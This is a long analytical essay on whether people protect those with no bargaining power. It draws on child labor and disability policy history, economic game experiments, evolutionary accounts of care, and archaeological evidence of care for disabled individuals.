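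Enforcement is harder to judge. The Economic Policy Institute counts 976 federal cases with child labor violations, involving 5,272 minors, in the 2025 fiscal year, the most cases since the Great Recession. It also notes that the Labor Department had publicized only three enforcement actions since January 2025, compared with 26 in the last year of the Biden administration. But press releases are a poor measure of enforcement, and the number of cases suggests that investigators were still working.

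Disabled people have also faced cuts, but allies with enough power have blocked or reversed some of them. In 2025 the British government proposed to tighten eligibility for Personal Independence Payment, which helps disabled people with extra living costs. More than 120 of its own members of Parliament backed a motion against the bill containing the change, and ministers dropped the change in July. They kept a cut to another health-related benefit that fell mainly on future claimants, most of whom did not yet know they would need it and so had no reason to protest. That October, during a government shutdown, the US Department of Education sent layoff notices to nearly all the staff who oversee special education. Congress canceled the layoffs in the law that ended the shutdown in November.

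### Threat, scarcity and moral regression

Buchanan and Powell attribute withdrawals of protection to fear rather than lack of leverage. Among early humans, a stranger might bring disease or violence, or take food without contributing. Trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a harmless one meant only a missed opportunity, so people evolved to err on the side of suspicion. Signs of threat trigger this suspicion, which stays dormant when people are safe. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good" and expect it to spread in secure, prosperous societies and to weaken when conditions become harsh, or when people merely come to believe that they have.

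Eugenics is one of their examples. Eugenicists compared people with supposedly bad genes to plague-carrying vermin and to sewage in the water supply. They calculated what generations of "defectives" would cost and predicted that civilization would collapse under the burden. This helps explain how people in locked institutions, who could threaten nobody, came to seem dangerous. Buck gained no bargaining power from being thought dangerous, just as the mill children gained none from their typhus.

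The Nazi killings fit this account too. Hitler backdated his written authorization to the first day of the war so that the killing would look like a wartime measure. American sterilization fits less well, because Virginia passed its law and the Supreme Court upheld it during the prosperous 1920s. Buchanan and Powell can reply that eugenicists had created a false sense of emergency. But somebody perceives a threat in almost any decade, so this version of the hypothesis is very hard to refute. Buchanan and Powell anticipate this objection and answer that falsifiability is no longer the "gold standard" for judging theories. That may be true, but a theory of regression should at least help us tell when regression is likely.

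Child labor laws are a harder case for the threat hypothesis. Fear of infection helped pass the 1802 Act protecting mill children, and the scarcity of jobs in the Depression helped pass the 1938 federal law. The recent loosening of child labor laws came in a rich country where employers were short of workers. In each case, how scarcity or danger affected children depended on what more powerful people wanted from them. The third-party explanation predicts this better than the threat hypothesis does.

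Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, objects that Buchanan and Powell concede most of the argument to pessimists, who think that human nature sets narrow limits to moral concern. If inclusive attitudes depend on peace and prosperity, they will be out of reach in the poor and violent societies that need them most. Sauer would rather rely on institutions that produce good behavior without requiring more sympathy. He compares them to science, which has let people learn far more than any individual could work out alone. Markets get strangers to cooperate without caring about one another, and elections make ambitious politicians pay attention to voters.

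Prosperity may help to secure protection, but less than Sauer suggests. It is not necessary, since Parliament limited apprentices' hours in 1802, when Britain was far poorer than most countries are now. Nor is it enough, since the United States and Germany were among the richest and best-educated countries in the world when they sterilized or killed disabled people.

A bigger problem with Sauer's remedy is that markets and elections work through leverage, so they would do nothing directly for people like Timothy, who have nothing to sell and cannot vote. Courts and inspectors are more promising, but Buck had a hearing, a lawyer and two rounds of appeal before the Supreme Court ruled against her, and German prosecutors ignored Galen's report although the law against murder was still in force. Institutions can make concern for the powerless more effective, but only if some of the people who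 run them share that concern or fear someone who does.

He also suggests redirecting disgust, which he considers easier to change than sympathy. Eugenicists used disgust against disabled people, but disgust may have helped the residents of Willowbrook if the television film made viewers disgusted with the institution rather than the children.

### Whether protection lasts longer with leverage

Nobody has counted how often groups with and without leverage gain protection, or how often they later lose it, so any comparison rests on a few well-known cases. Groups without leverage probably gain protection less often and later. American disability law developed in roughly that order, but public sympathy could also explain it.

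There is better evidence that such protection is weaker in practice. Enforcement was poor for the mill apprentices, for disabled Americans before the 1977 protests and for the residents of Willowbrook, and it generally improved when people with votes, lawyers or publicity pressed for it. But these cases all involve dependents, and employers also break laws that protect adult workers. Only a systematic comparison could show how much of the difference in enforcement comes from bargaining power.

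The claim that protection without leverage is easier to reverse has the least support. The Nazis destroyed Germany's trade unions, which had millions of members, in May 1933, more than six years before they began killing patients. Black men in the American South voted in large numbers after the Civil War, then lost the vote through violence and discriminatory laws. Both groups had leverage, but their opponents had more. Leverage may affect how quickly people recover from a loss, since unions and voters can reorganize. Virginia's sterilization law, by contrast, lasted fifty years, and its victims had to wait for others to act for them.

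## Experiments on how people treat powerless recipients

Groups that differ in power usually differ in other ways too. Mill apprentices had less power than the adults who worked beside them, but they were also younger, easier to pity and legally in the care of a parish. Laboratory experiments can change how much power a person has while keeping almost everything else the same.

### Separating fear from concern

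In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the proposed split by giving up her own share, but in the dictator game she has to accept it. An ultimatum proposer may make a good offer because she wants to be fair or because she fears rejection. Fear of rejection can't explain why a dictator gives money away.

Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, report that people usually offer about half the money in the ultimatum game and that recipients rarely accept less than 40 percent. People give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse the split. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* summarizes Engel's meta-analysis of 616 versions of the dictator game, which found that dictators gave away 28 percent on average and that about 64 percent of them gave something.

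Out of $10, ultimatum proposers offer about $5 on average, and dictators give $2.80. If people care equally about the recipient in both games, concern for the recipient accounts for $2.80 of the ultimatum offer and fear of rejection accounts for the other $2.20. But a proposer who faces a veto may see the game as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself, while a dictator knows that the recipient's payment depends entirely on her. If so, dictators act on more concern than ultimatum proposers do, and fear accounts for more than $2.20 of the ultimatum offer.

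Some evidence suggests that people think about dictator and ultimatum games differently. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, participants first played a game of chance that could double the money they had to divide. Dictators who won gave about 37 percent, compared with about 27 percent for those whose money had stayed the same. Ultimatum proposers who won became more selfish. It is hard to see why good luck would have opposite effects in the two games if an ultimatum offer were just a dictator's gift plus an amount added for fear of rejection.

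### A little power or none

Experimenters can also give recipients a partial veto. In a version of the ultimatum game that Ramzi Suleiman introduced in 1996, rejection multiplies both shares by δ, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a proposer keeps $8 and offers $2. If the recipient rejects the offer, the proposer loses 8(1 − δ) dollars and the recipient loses 2(1 − δ). When δ is 0, as in the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer loses the whole $8. When δ is 0.9, the proposer loses only 80 cents, and when δ is 1, rejection has no effect. A proposer who acted only on fear of rejection would offer less as δ rose, and least when it reached 1.

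Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, used a modified ultimatum game to compare recipients who had more power, less power or none. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted toward the proposer, but rose again when recipients were completely powerless. The researchers attributed the rise to proposers seeing the situation differently and feeling socially responsible when the recipient had no power. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes a similar, earlier finding by Van Dijk and Vermunt that dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly.

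The recipients did not predict this. They expected to get more when they had more power, and they preferred more power to less, especially when the alternative was having none.

A recipient with a full veto can usually expect about half the money, and one with no veto can expect 28 percent, so the recipients in the experiments by Handgraaf and colleagues had some reason to prefer having power. Their mistake was to assume that even a little power must be better than none. In *Willingness to be the recipient during the dictator game*, only ten of fifty participants said they would rather be the recipient than the dictator. The other forty had good reason not to, since the average gift was 258 out of 900 yen and a dictator could keep everything. The ten who preferred to be recipients gave away 416 yen on average, against 218 for the rest, so perhaps generous people expect others to be generous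 too.

The British factory law of 1833 followed a similar pattern. Adult mill workers had some power, but not enough to win shorter hours. Parliament did not consider their hours its responsibility, and it gave the most protection to the youngest children, who had the least power.

Gordon and Puurtinen did not find the same rise in generosity toward powerless recipients. They put 256 students at a Finnish university into groups of four, each with one proposer and three recipients, for twenty rounds. In each round the proposer divided 100 points and had to give every recipient at least 10. The recipients could then pay some of their points into a common pot. The more they paid, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything she had kept that round. In some groups a small payment was usually enough to make the proposer lose her points, in others nearly everyone had to pay the maximum,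 and in others still the recipients could not resist at all. Proposers made their first division in round 2, before anyone knew about the pot.

| Resistance | Share of rounds in which it succeeded | Offer in round 2, before the pot | Offer in round 3 | Average offer from round 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 56.0 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
| Medium | 16% | 54.7 | 57.9 | 62.6 |
| Hard | 2% | 50.6 | 57.6 | 52.4 |
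| Impossible | – | 46.3 | 49.1 | 51.2 |

An equal split would have given the three recipients 75 points between them. As the leverage account predicts, proposers offered more when resistance was easy, and they did so as soon as they learned about the pot, before anyone had used it. The gap in offers between easy and impossible resistance probably overstates the effect of the threat, though, because proposers in the easy groups happened to offer about 10 points more before they knew that resistance was possible.

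The last two rows come closest to comparing a little power with none. Recipients who could hardly ever resist got 52.4 points, and those who could never resist got 51.2, so being completely powerless did not get them more. Several features of the game may explain why. The proposer was responsible for three people instead of one. The guaranteed 10 points may have eased her conscience, and a computer had opened the game by giving her 70 points, which may have made large shares seem normal. The rise in the earlier experiments may also depend on details that nobody has yet identified. This evidence does not justify treating that rise as a general law.

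Removing the recipients' power lowered offers, but proposers still gave 21 points more than the rules required.

### Millionaires and poor recipients

Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, tested people with at least a million euros in the bank. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes the dictator version of the experiment, in which each millionaire received 100 euros and decided how much to share with another person. Some knew that the other person was also a millionaire, and others knew that the person earned less than 12,500 euros a year.

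The millionaires gave more to low-income people who had no power than to those who could punish an unfair offer by rejecting it in the ultimatum game. They were also more generous than the participants in any earlier study. Pity for the poor cannot explain the difference between the two games, because the recipients were poor in both. Fear of punishment cannot explain it either, because it should have made the millionaires more generous in the ultimatum game. The result fits the idea that people see the exchange as a negotiation, rather than a chance to give, when the recipient has a veto.

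However, 100 euros is almost nothing to a millionaire, so the experiment is better evidence of what rich people think they should do than of what they would sacrifice. They may also apply this standard only to money. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* reports on research by Tutic and colleagues, who used dictator games to compare gifts of money with gifts of time. They found that people of higher status were more selfish with their time. Dependent people need both money and time, and although taxpayers can pay for a carer's hours, it is harder to buy them a friend or an attentive guardian.

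### What power does to compassion

Other research suggests that power makes people less caring. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues asked students how powerful they generally felt, then had pairs tell each other about something that had made them suffer. According to Medical Xpress' *Are power and compassion mutually exclusive?* (2008), listeners who felt more powerful reported less compassion and less distress. Their heart rates also slowed, a sign that they were calming themselves, and they were less interested in befriending their partners. Luo and Schnall's *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (2023) found across five studies that powerful participants had less empathy for people in pain.

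The study of students cannot show that power caused the difference, because people who are naturally calm may also feel more powerful. A larger problem is that most research of this kind compares powerful people with less powerful ones, whereas the leverage account concerns the power of the recipient. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Of the 279 that relied on experiments alone, 163 varied only the power of the person acting, and 13 varied only the power of the recipient. The review also points to growing evidence that powerful people can be attentive to the needs of others.

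Both findings could be true. A dictator may feel less for the recipient than an equal would and still believe she has a duty to share. Protection would then depend more on what powerful people believe they owe than on how much they feel for the recipient, and people can revise those beliefs.

In the first experiment in *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022), 247 people in Britain worked in pairs to earn 100 units of money and then bargained over it in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, each person received a fallback payment. In equal pairs, both people received 35 units, while in unequal pairs one received 60 and the other 10.

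Proposers with the high fallback kept 8.5 units more than proposers in equal pairs, much less than the 25 more they could have tried to take. A recipient who cares only about money will accept anything above her fallback, so a selfish proposer could keep almost 65 units in an equal pair and almost 90 against a recipient whose fallback was 10. Most people in these experiments, strong or weak, stayed close to an equal split.

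The stronger players also thought they deserved more than players in equal pairs thought they did. Recipients with the low fallback would accept offers about 13 units lower than recipients in equal pairs would, but in most conditions they still considered an equal split fair. In the third experiment, a computer bargained for the participants, and their share no longer shaped their views of fairness in the same way. Apparently, people who take more for themselves then persuade themselves that they were entitled to it.

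In the exception, Lois and Riedl assigned the fallbacks according to performance on an earlier task, and recipients who had done badly came to think they deserved less. This is troubling for disabled people because schools and employers routinely sort them by performance, and some may come to accept poor treatment as fair.

All the recipients in this experiment could reject an offer, so it shows how people treat someone with less power rather than someone with none. Lois and Riedl acknowledge that people sometimes see power as a responsibility for others instead of a chance to gain, and leave that possibility to future research.

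### Onlookers and anonymity

Generosity to the powerless could still be self-interested, because dictator-game players may give so that others will think well of them. This motive does not by itself explain why onlookers admire kindness to people who can do nothing in return. *When it pays to be kind* (Inesi, Adams and Gupta, 2021) offers part of an explanation. In three experiments, participants were more likely to reward an employee who had been generous to a less powerful co-worker than one who had been generous to a more powerful one. In two of the experiments, they paid the rewards out of their own money. The third indicated that they were judging the employee's motives. Someone who is kind to the boss may be after a promotion, so the kindness reveals little about their character.

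Onlookers could reason this way without caring about the weaker co-worker. People choosing a business partner would like to know how a candidate treats those who cannot retaliate, because they may one day be unable to retaliate themselves. A powerless person would then be useful to others as a test of character. On this view, Timothy W.'s helpers could have gained a good reputation because he could do nothing for them.

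But the test is informative only if some people are kind for reasons other than reputation. If everyone helped the powerless only to impress onlookers, their help would not predict how they behaved when nobody was looking, and a sensible onlooker would ignore it. Reputation can therefore spread and strengthen kindness to the powerless, but it works best where some of that kindness is already sincere.

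Anonymity should help to separate the two. In most of these games the players do not know one another's names, so recipients cannot tell others how a particular player behaved. But the experimenter may still see each decision. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes an experiment in which participants watched film clips about power and dominance before being asked to share money with a girl in need. The clips' effect depended on whether the experimenter was watching.

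In a double-blind experiment, not even the experimenter can link a decision to a person. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren used this design in *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), and also made the dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions. Under these conditions, more than nine in ten gave nothing. Anonymity was only part of the reason, since most dictators who had earned their money kept all of it even when the experimenter could see what they did. People seem to feel much less obliged to share with a powerless stranger when they have earned the money than when an experimenter has just given it to them. Taxpayers have usually earned their money too, so ordinary dictator games probably exaggerate how willing they are to give it up.

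Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, also kept decisions hidden from everyone. Students in Zurich bargained online over who would do 300 tedious sums. If the recipient rejected the proposed division, the total doubled to 600, and the rules sometimes gave most of the extra work to the proposer and sometimes to the recipient. Proposers took advantage of weak recipients by leaving them more of the sums. But how much participants donated to the Red Cross did not depend on how much power they had held in the game.

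Those donations are hard to explain by a wish to impress others, because nobody could trace them. The donors may still have wanted to think well of themselves, a motive no experimenter can remove. But that motive, like Johnson's "spiritual interest", is hard to tell apart from a conscience. People may also behave as if others were watching even when they know nobody is, a habit that could have evolved when secrets were harder to keep. Such a habit would still protect the powerless, though the person who had it would gain nothing from it in that moment.

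### From ten euros to a lifetime of care

The sums in these experiments are small. Gordon and Puurtinen's students earned about 14 euros each for less than an hour, including 5 euros for turning up. Public support for a person with an intellectual disability can cost thousands of times as much every year, often for life. Students who give up a few euros because they feel responsible for someone might not be willing to pay that much. The encounters are also brief. Lois and Riedl's participants bargained only once, so nobody had time to grow tired of helping or to become attached to the person they helped.

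How much people give also depends on what other choices they have. In an ordinary dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. Nicholas Bardsley found in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008) that people gave less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient. Keeping everything no longer looked like the meanest option, and some who would otherwise have given felt free to give nothing. People with real power over dependents can nearly always take something from them, as the master sweeps and the managers of Willowbrook did. Ordinary dictator games may therefore understate the danger of such power.

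Most participants in these experiments were students or other adults in rich countries who had grown up with similar ideas about sharing. Scientific American's *The surprising role of fairness in economic decision making* describes research in which people in seven countries were about equally likely to show noblesse oblige, the generosity that custom expects of those in a stronger position. The seven included Japan and Singapore, where people accept hierarchy more readily than in Australia or Canada. This is some evidence that the response does not depend on one country's values, but all seven are wealthy and have courts, schools and welfare programs from which people learn to expect some help for the weak.

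The recipients came from the same societies, and usually the same universities, as the people who decided what they got. They were powerless for an hour and would be equals again afterward. A student's sharing with another student under these conditions does not show that she would share with someone who is permanently dependent, or whom people around her regard as less than human. The doctors who ran the T4 program had complete power over their patients, and that power did not make them feel responsible for keeping the patients alive.

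## Evolutionary and archaeological evidence on care for dependents

Experiments cannot show when people began to care about the powerless, because every participant grew up in a society that teaches some version of this concern. This concern looks surprising in evolutionary terms because natural selection favors traits that help their carriers leave descendants, and food given to someone who can never repay it could have gone to the giver's own children. If people have cared for such dependents since prehistory, modern disability law may only extend an old habit, whereas a recent start would mean that the explanation must lie mostly in history and culture.

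### Relatives, favors and reputation

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how selection can favor helping relatives. Because relatives share genes, a gene that makes its carrier help them can spread through their children as well as the carrier's own. Let *b* be the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, *c* the number the helper gives up, and *r* their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a particular gene through common descent. Selection favors helping if

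$$rb > c$$

Suppose that regularly giving food reduces a woman's number of offspring by 0.1 on average and increases the recipient's by 0.3. If the recipient is her own child, their relatedness, *r*, is 1/2, so the benefit counts as 0.15 and selection favors giving. For a niece, *r* is 1/4 and the benefit counts as only 0.075, which is less than the woman gives up. For an unrelated child, the benefit counts as zero. A grandmother past childbearing gives up less by helping. If she gives up only 0.02, selection favors feeding a grandchild, whose relatedness to her is also 1/4.

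Under Hamilton's rule, the reproductive benefit *b* of caring for a child is zero if the child will never have children and cannot help relatives who might. Selection would therefore favor parents who gave their food and time to someone else. But parents love children without calculating *b*. They evolved to respond emotionally to a baby's face, cries and touch, and they can become attached to any baby. This may be why Timothy W.'s mother fought for him, even though Hamilton's rule would not predict it.

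Reciprocity can explain help between people who are not related, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. If *w* is the chance that the recipient will later return an equally valuable favor, the helper gains on average when *wb* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the helper's loss. If the benefit is three times the loss, *w* must be more than one third. For someone who can never repay, *w* is zero, so the condition is never met.

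Reputation could support care for anyone at all, since the reward comes from onlookers, but only where they already admire such care.

### Raising children together

Parental feeling can also extend to unrelated people. In *The Space Between*, Clarke (2019) proposes that morality began with mothers, and complains that most accounts of how it evolved concentrate on men hunting and fighting. Human babies cannot cling to their mothers or keep themselves warm, and children in hunter-gatherer societies depend on others for food for about 15 years. Yet women in these societies give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. A mother would often have had two or three dependent children at once, more than she could easily manage alone.

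The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that early humans solved this problem by sharing the work among grandmothers, older siblings, aunts, fathers and unrelated members of the group. Kristen Hawkes, another anthropologist, emphasizes the food that grandmothers gathered. Kin selection explains much of this help, but not the help from people outside the family. Clarke points out that animals of many species readily give parental care to young that are not their own, and cites a lioness that adopted a baby oryx. In her account, women had already extended care from their own infants to the wider group, so including strangers took only a further step.

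This explanation of why people respond to other people's children is attractive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hrdy infers early humans' way of life from that of recent foragers and other primates, as the NDPR review of *A Better Ape* points out. Clarke admits that her story fits the evidence no better than some of its rivals. She also notes that mothers can be ruthless toward anyone who seems to threaten their children, and that maternal care depends on the mother's own circumstances.

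Reputation and misdirected parental care are the two mechanisms that could produce care for unrelated people who can never repay it. Misdirected parental care should be stronger toward people who look and behave like young children, so it explains sympathy for climbing boys better than support for a disabled man of fifty.

### The inclusivist anomaly

Buchanan and Powell argue that evolutionary explanations cannot account for how widely many people now extend moral concern. They call this the "inclusivist anomaly". Their examples are laws against cruelty to animals, the belief that moral rules apply equally to all races and both sexes, human rights, and protection for people who can neither contribute nor pose a threat. A country might become more productive by withdrawing basic support from some disabled people or children, but people generally do not accept this as a reason to do so. Buchanan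 and Powell are arguing against conservative thinkers who infer from the tribal origins of morality that concern cannot extend much further than it already has.

Buchanan and Powell argue against the idea that inclusive morality is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped people survive and reproduce. For most of human history, they say, it would have done the reverse. Early groups depended on killing animals and later on using them for labor, and a group that gave full moral weight to its enemies would have been vulnerable to groups that did not. On Philip Kitcher's account of morality, inclusion became useful only recently, as the world grew more connected. Buchanan and Powell object that this would mean rights for disabled people and very young children were not moral progress, since the people who granted them gained nothing in return.

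Another proposal treats generosity as a display, like a peacock's tail. A large tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, and peahens prefer males that have one. Someone who gives freely to helpless strangers may similarly show that he has resources to spare. Buchanan and Powell reply that this generosity would have to win people enough extra mates to outweigh its disadvantages, and that this advantage would have to have spread inclusive morality through the population. They find neither claim plausible enough to take seriously. They dismiss the proposal too quickly, since experiments have found that onlookers reward kindness to the weak. But a taste for such displays would have to be very old, so it would not explain why so many societies only recently began to protect people with profound disabilities.

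Buchanan and Powell raise the same difficulty about timing in their main reply to the idea that inclusion is a by-product of some other adaptation. Biologists have explained the unusually large clitoris of female spotted hyenas, for example, as a by-product of selection for aggression, which raised the females' testosterone. A by-product like this appears along with the adaptation. Humans have been able to follow rules and take another person's point of view for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, but Buchanan and Powell say that for nearly all of that time very few people showed anything like today's inclusive morality. They accept that a by-product can appear late if it depends on a change in the environment, but they say that defenders of the by-product explanation must identify that change and that none has done so.

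Charles Darwin had a looser version of this idea. He thought that once small tribes had joined into nations, people would reason that they should extend their sympathies to all their fellow citizens, and then to all humans. Buchanan and Powell think he was on the right track, but that he explained only how inclusion was possible, not why only some societies developed it.

Inclusive morality could also be a misfiring of empathy. Unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim rarely married one another, apparently because a mechanism that prevents incest reacted to anyone they had lived with when very young. Similarly, television may trigger an empathy that evolved for members of one's own small group. Buchanan and Powell reply that closeness does not guarantee empathy. In the Rwandan genocide, many killers used machetes on their own neighbors. They add that people have learned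 to produce empathy for strangers deliberately, and that somebody must first have wanted to do so. The film of Willowbrook, for example, may well have worked by triggering viewers' empathy, but the doctors and reporters who got the cameras in had already decided that the residents mattered.

Buchanan and Powell's own explanation relies on what they call "open-ended normativity", the ability to examine the rules one follows and change them, even at a cost to one's own reproduction. Prehistoric humans presumably had this ability too, so the time lag is also a problem for this explanation. Buchanan and Powell respond that people use the ability to include others mainly when they are safe and prosperous. But a rise in safety and prosperity is the kind of environmental change that they asked defenders of by-product explanations to find. Someone could say that empathy is old, that fear used to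 confine it to the group, and that safety let it extend further. The time lag is strong evidence that evolved psychology is not enough by itself, but it does not show that reflection was the missing factor.

### The critics

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who want research into drugs and other biomedical ways of making people more moral, doubt that safety would have this effect. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they argue that people who stop fearing outsiders may simply begin to trade with them. Outsiders with nothing to trade would escape hostility but would still not matter for their own sake. This is a serious objection for dependents, because few people feared Timothy in the first place, and he needed others to spend money on him.

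Persson and Savulescu think that concern tends to spread to outsiders who prove useful, which would not help him either. But they also think that vividly imagining someone else's pain makes most people want to relieve it, unless hostility, disgust or contempt stops them from imagining it. This could extend concern to anyone who can suffer, and may explain why campaigners so often used photographs and testimony.

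In their earlier paper, *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) question how large the anomaly is. They distinguish the morality that governments proclaim from what people do. European Union law requires "full regard" for the welfare of animals, yet farmers there raise and kill billions of them for food. Only a few rich countries meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Persson and Savulescu think evolution has hard-wired people to care most about close relatives and very little about strangers, and that no argument will make parents impartial between their own children and others. This is a fair reason not to treat laws as evidence of feelings, but it applies less well to disability, since American taxpayers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on people with intellectual disabilities, nearly all of whom are strangers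 to them.

The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, reviewing Buchanan and Powell's book, explain the time lag differently. They argue that abolitionism and human rights depended on norms, knowledge and informal institutions that societies had built up over thousands of years, even though their success looks sudden. Theories of cultural evolution describe how such things spread or die out as people pass them on, and allow for deliberate reflection as one source of the new ideas that then compete. Buchanan and Powell object that people's tendency to copy the majority cannot explain how inclusive norms first became common. Brownstein and Kelly's approach suggests where an answer might be found, but it requires a detailed history of each norm. Such a history might include details such as congressional staff copying the wording of Section 504 from laws on race and sex.

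Brownstein and Kelly also think that Buchanan and Powell neglect the moral value of ties to family, friends and neighborhood, which the growth of states and global markets may have weakened. This matters for dependents because a legal right to a carer does not replace visits from family. Other commentators, according to Buchanan and Powell's *Reply to Comments*, doubted that wider inclusion is moral progress, but the anomaly would need explaining even if they were right.

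Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, argues that adults organize children's surroundings so thoroughly that each generation can reliably acquire a morality without inheriting it genetically. If he is right, the large differences between the moralities of different periods are less surprising. Clarke uses his work to argue that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to their opponents by accepting that hostility to outsiders is partly innate, since children show it at about three, after plenty of opportunity to learn it. Sterelny disagrees with her about mothers, however, and thinks cooperative hunting and foraging shaped human evolution more than shared child care did, because a whole hunting party must coordinate at once while child care needs only two people. Clarke doubts this, citing the difficulty of getting several small children out of the house on time.

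### Whether children belong in the anomaly

Care for children is the weakest example of the anomaly, and Buchanan and Powell reasonably mention children only in passing. Kin selection explains why parents care for them, shared child-rearing explains why other adults help, and most children will eventually help their group in return. All of this is old, but states have only recently begun to protect children from their own parents and employers, and to spend money on children whom the taxpayers will never meet. Evolved feelings help to explain why appeals on behalf of children succeed, but the people who sent boys up chimneys were capable of the same feelings. Children who will never become independent are better examples of the anomaly, and adults with profound disabilities are the best.

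In some studies, younger children have wider moral concern than older ones, which complicates the usual picture that concern starts with the family and widens as people learn to reason. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies. In one, children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen, and said whether a bystander had to help. The youngest said yes whether the bystander was a parent, a friend or a stranger. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to help. In India and Japan, older children generally still included friends and strangers, and in Uganda they did so even more than the youngest did.

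Younger American children also gave less weight to how far away the person in need was. When asked to choose between human and animal lives, children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults saved one person rather than a hundred dogs.

Young children do not seem to limit the duty to help to people who can return the help. But the studies do not show that wide concern is innate, since five-year-olds have spent years hearing adults tell them to be kind to everyone. Children that young may also not understand what a helper gives up. Marshall and colleagues stress that they reviewed judgments rather than behavior, on which the evidence is mixed. In some experiments, older children give strangers more stickers than younger children do. Marshall and colleagues also warn that people can want to protect a group without treating it as equal. Women and children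 went first into the *Titanic*'s lifeboats in 1912, when most American women could not vote and many American children worked. The differences between countries are the most useful finding here, because they suggest that what children learn can either narrow their early concern or preserve it.

### What bones can show about care

Skeletons provide a partial check on the claim that wide concern appeared very late. To infer care from a skeleton, archaeologists first diagnose the injury or disease. Healed bone, or the person's age at death, shows how long they lived with it. The archaeologists then estimate which everyday tasks the person could not have managed, such as walking to a new camp, and infer that someone else must have helped. Each step adds uncertainty. Skeptics such as Katherine Dettwyler and David DeGusta argue that researchers tend to underestimate what disabled people can do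 for themselves.

The best-known case is Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago. He died between the ages of 40 and 50. A blow had crushed the bone around his left eye, his right arm ended above the elbow, and he walked abnormally. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017) report in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* that bony growths had also blocked his ear canals, leaving him effectively deaf in the right ear and probably hard of hearing in the left. He would have had trouble hearing a predator or following a hunt.

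Wild apes survive some of these injuries without much help. Those that have lost an eye manage well, and those that have lost a hand or foot in a snare can still climb and find food. Trinkaus and Villotte accept that Shanidar 1 might have survived several of his injuries if each had been his only one, but argue that together they would have made him dependent on others. Their argument is convincing, but his case is weak evidence of care for people who can never repay it. He may have been useful to his group before his injuries and perhaps after them, and his companions may have been relatives.

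A much older skull comes from the Sima de los Huesos, a pit in northern Spain with human remains about 430,000 years old. It belonged to a child, and some of its joints had closed too early, which deformed the head and face. Trinkaus and Villotte, following the anthropologist Jean-Jacques Hublin, think the child's survival past infancy implies more care than ape mothers give. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. Nobody has established how far the condition affected the child's brain, so we don't know how much help the child needed. If the child looked unusual but had normal abilities, it would have needed acceptance more than nursing.

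Conde-Valverde and colleagues describe what may be a better case, a piece of a child's skull from the Cova Negra cave in eastern Spain. Scans of the inner ear showed several malformations, including a channel about seven times as wide as the Neanderthal average. The child must have had severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo. The researchers ruled out five other syndromes and concluded that the child probably had Down syndrome, the only one that fitted all the malformations. The width of another canal suggests that the child lived to at least six.

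Babies with Down syndrome often suck weakly and learn to walk late. A mother in a group that moved often would have struggled to feed and carry such a child alone for years, so Conde-Valverde and colleagues infer that others helped her. They compare the child with a wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived for 23 months. Its older sister helped look after it until she had her own baby, and the young chimpanzee died after she stopped helping.

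The diagnosis rests on a single bone from a disturbed, undated layer that also held later material. A statistical comparison of the ear canals gave a 94 percent probability that the child was a Neanderthal. But *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* reports 13 unusual members of our own species whose inner ears also look closer to Neanderthals', and the Cova Negra child falls within their range. This makes the ear canals a less reliable guide to species, although measurements of the cochlea also point to a Neanderthal. The child's species matters less than whether it received care, and the argument that it did is fairly good. As with the chimpanzee, however, the helpers could all have been family. The case is evidence against the idea that prehistoric people helped only those who could repay them, but kin selection is enough to explain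 it.

Other children with Down syndrome died much younger. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* (Rohrlach et al., 2024) identified seven children with Down syndrome in ancient DNA from 9,855 people, including one already published. None lived beyond 16 months. Many babies with the condition have heart defects that nobody could repair until the twentieth century, so these early deaths are not evidence of neglect. Some of the children were buried carefully, which suggests that their communities accepted them.

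### Infanticide and exposure

Skeletons are a biased record of how people treated disabled infants. A child who lived for six years leaves evidence of care, but the bones of newborns rarely survive, and those that do seldom show whether the baby died naturally. Written records and anthropologists' reports are less reassuring. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed descriptions of 60 societies. Thirty-five of the descriptions gave circumstances in which people killed infants, and 21 of those included the infant's deformity or serious illness.

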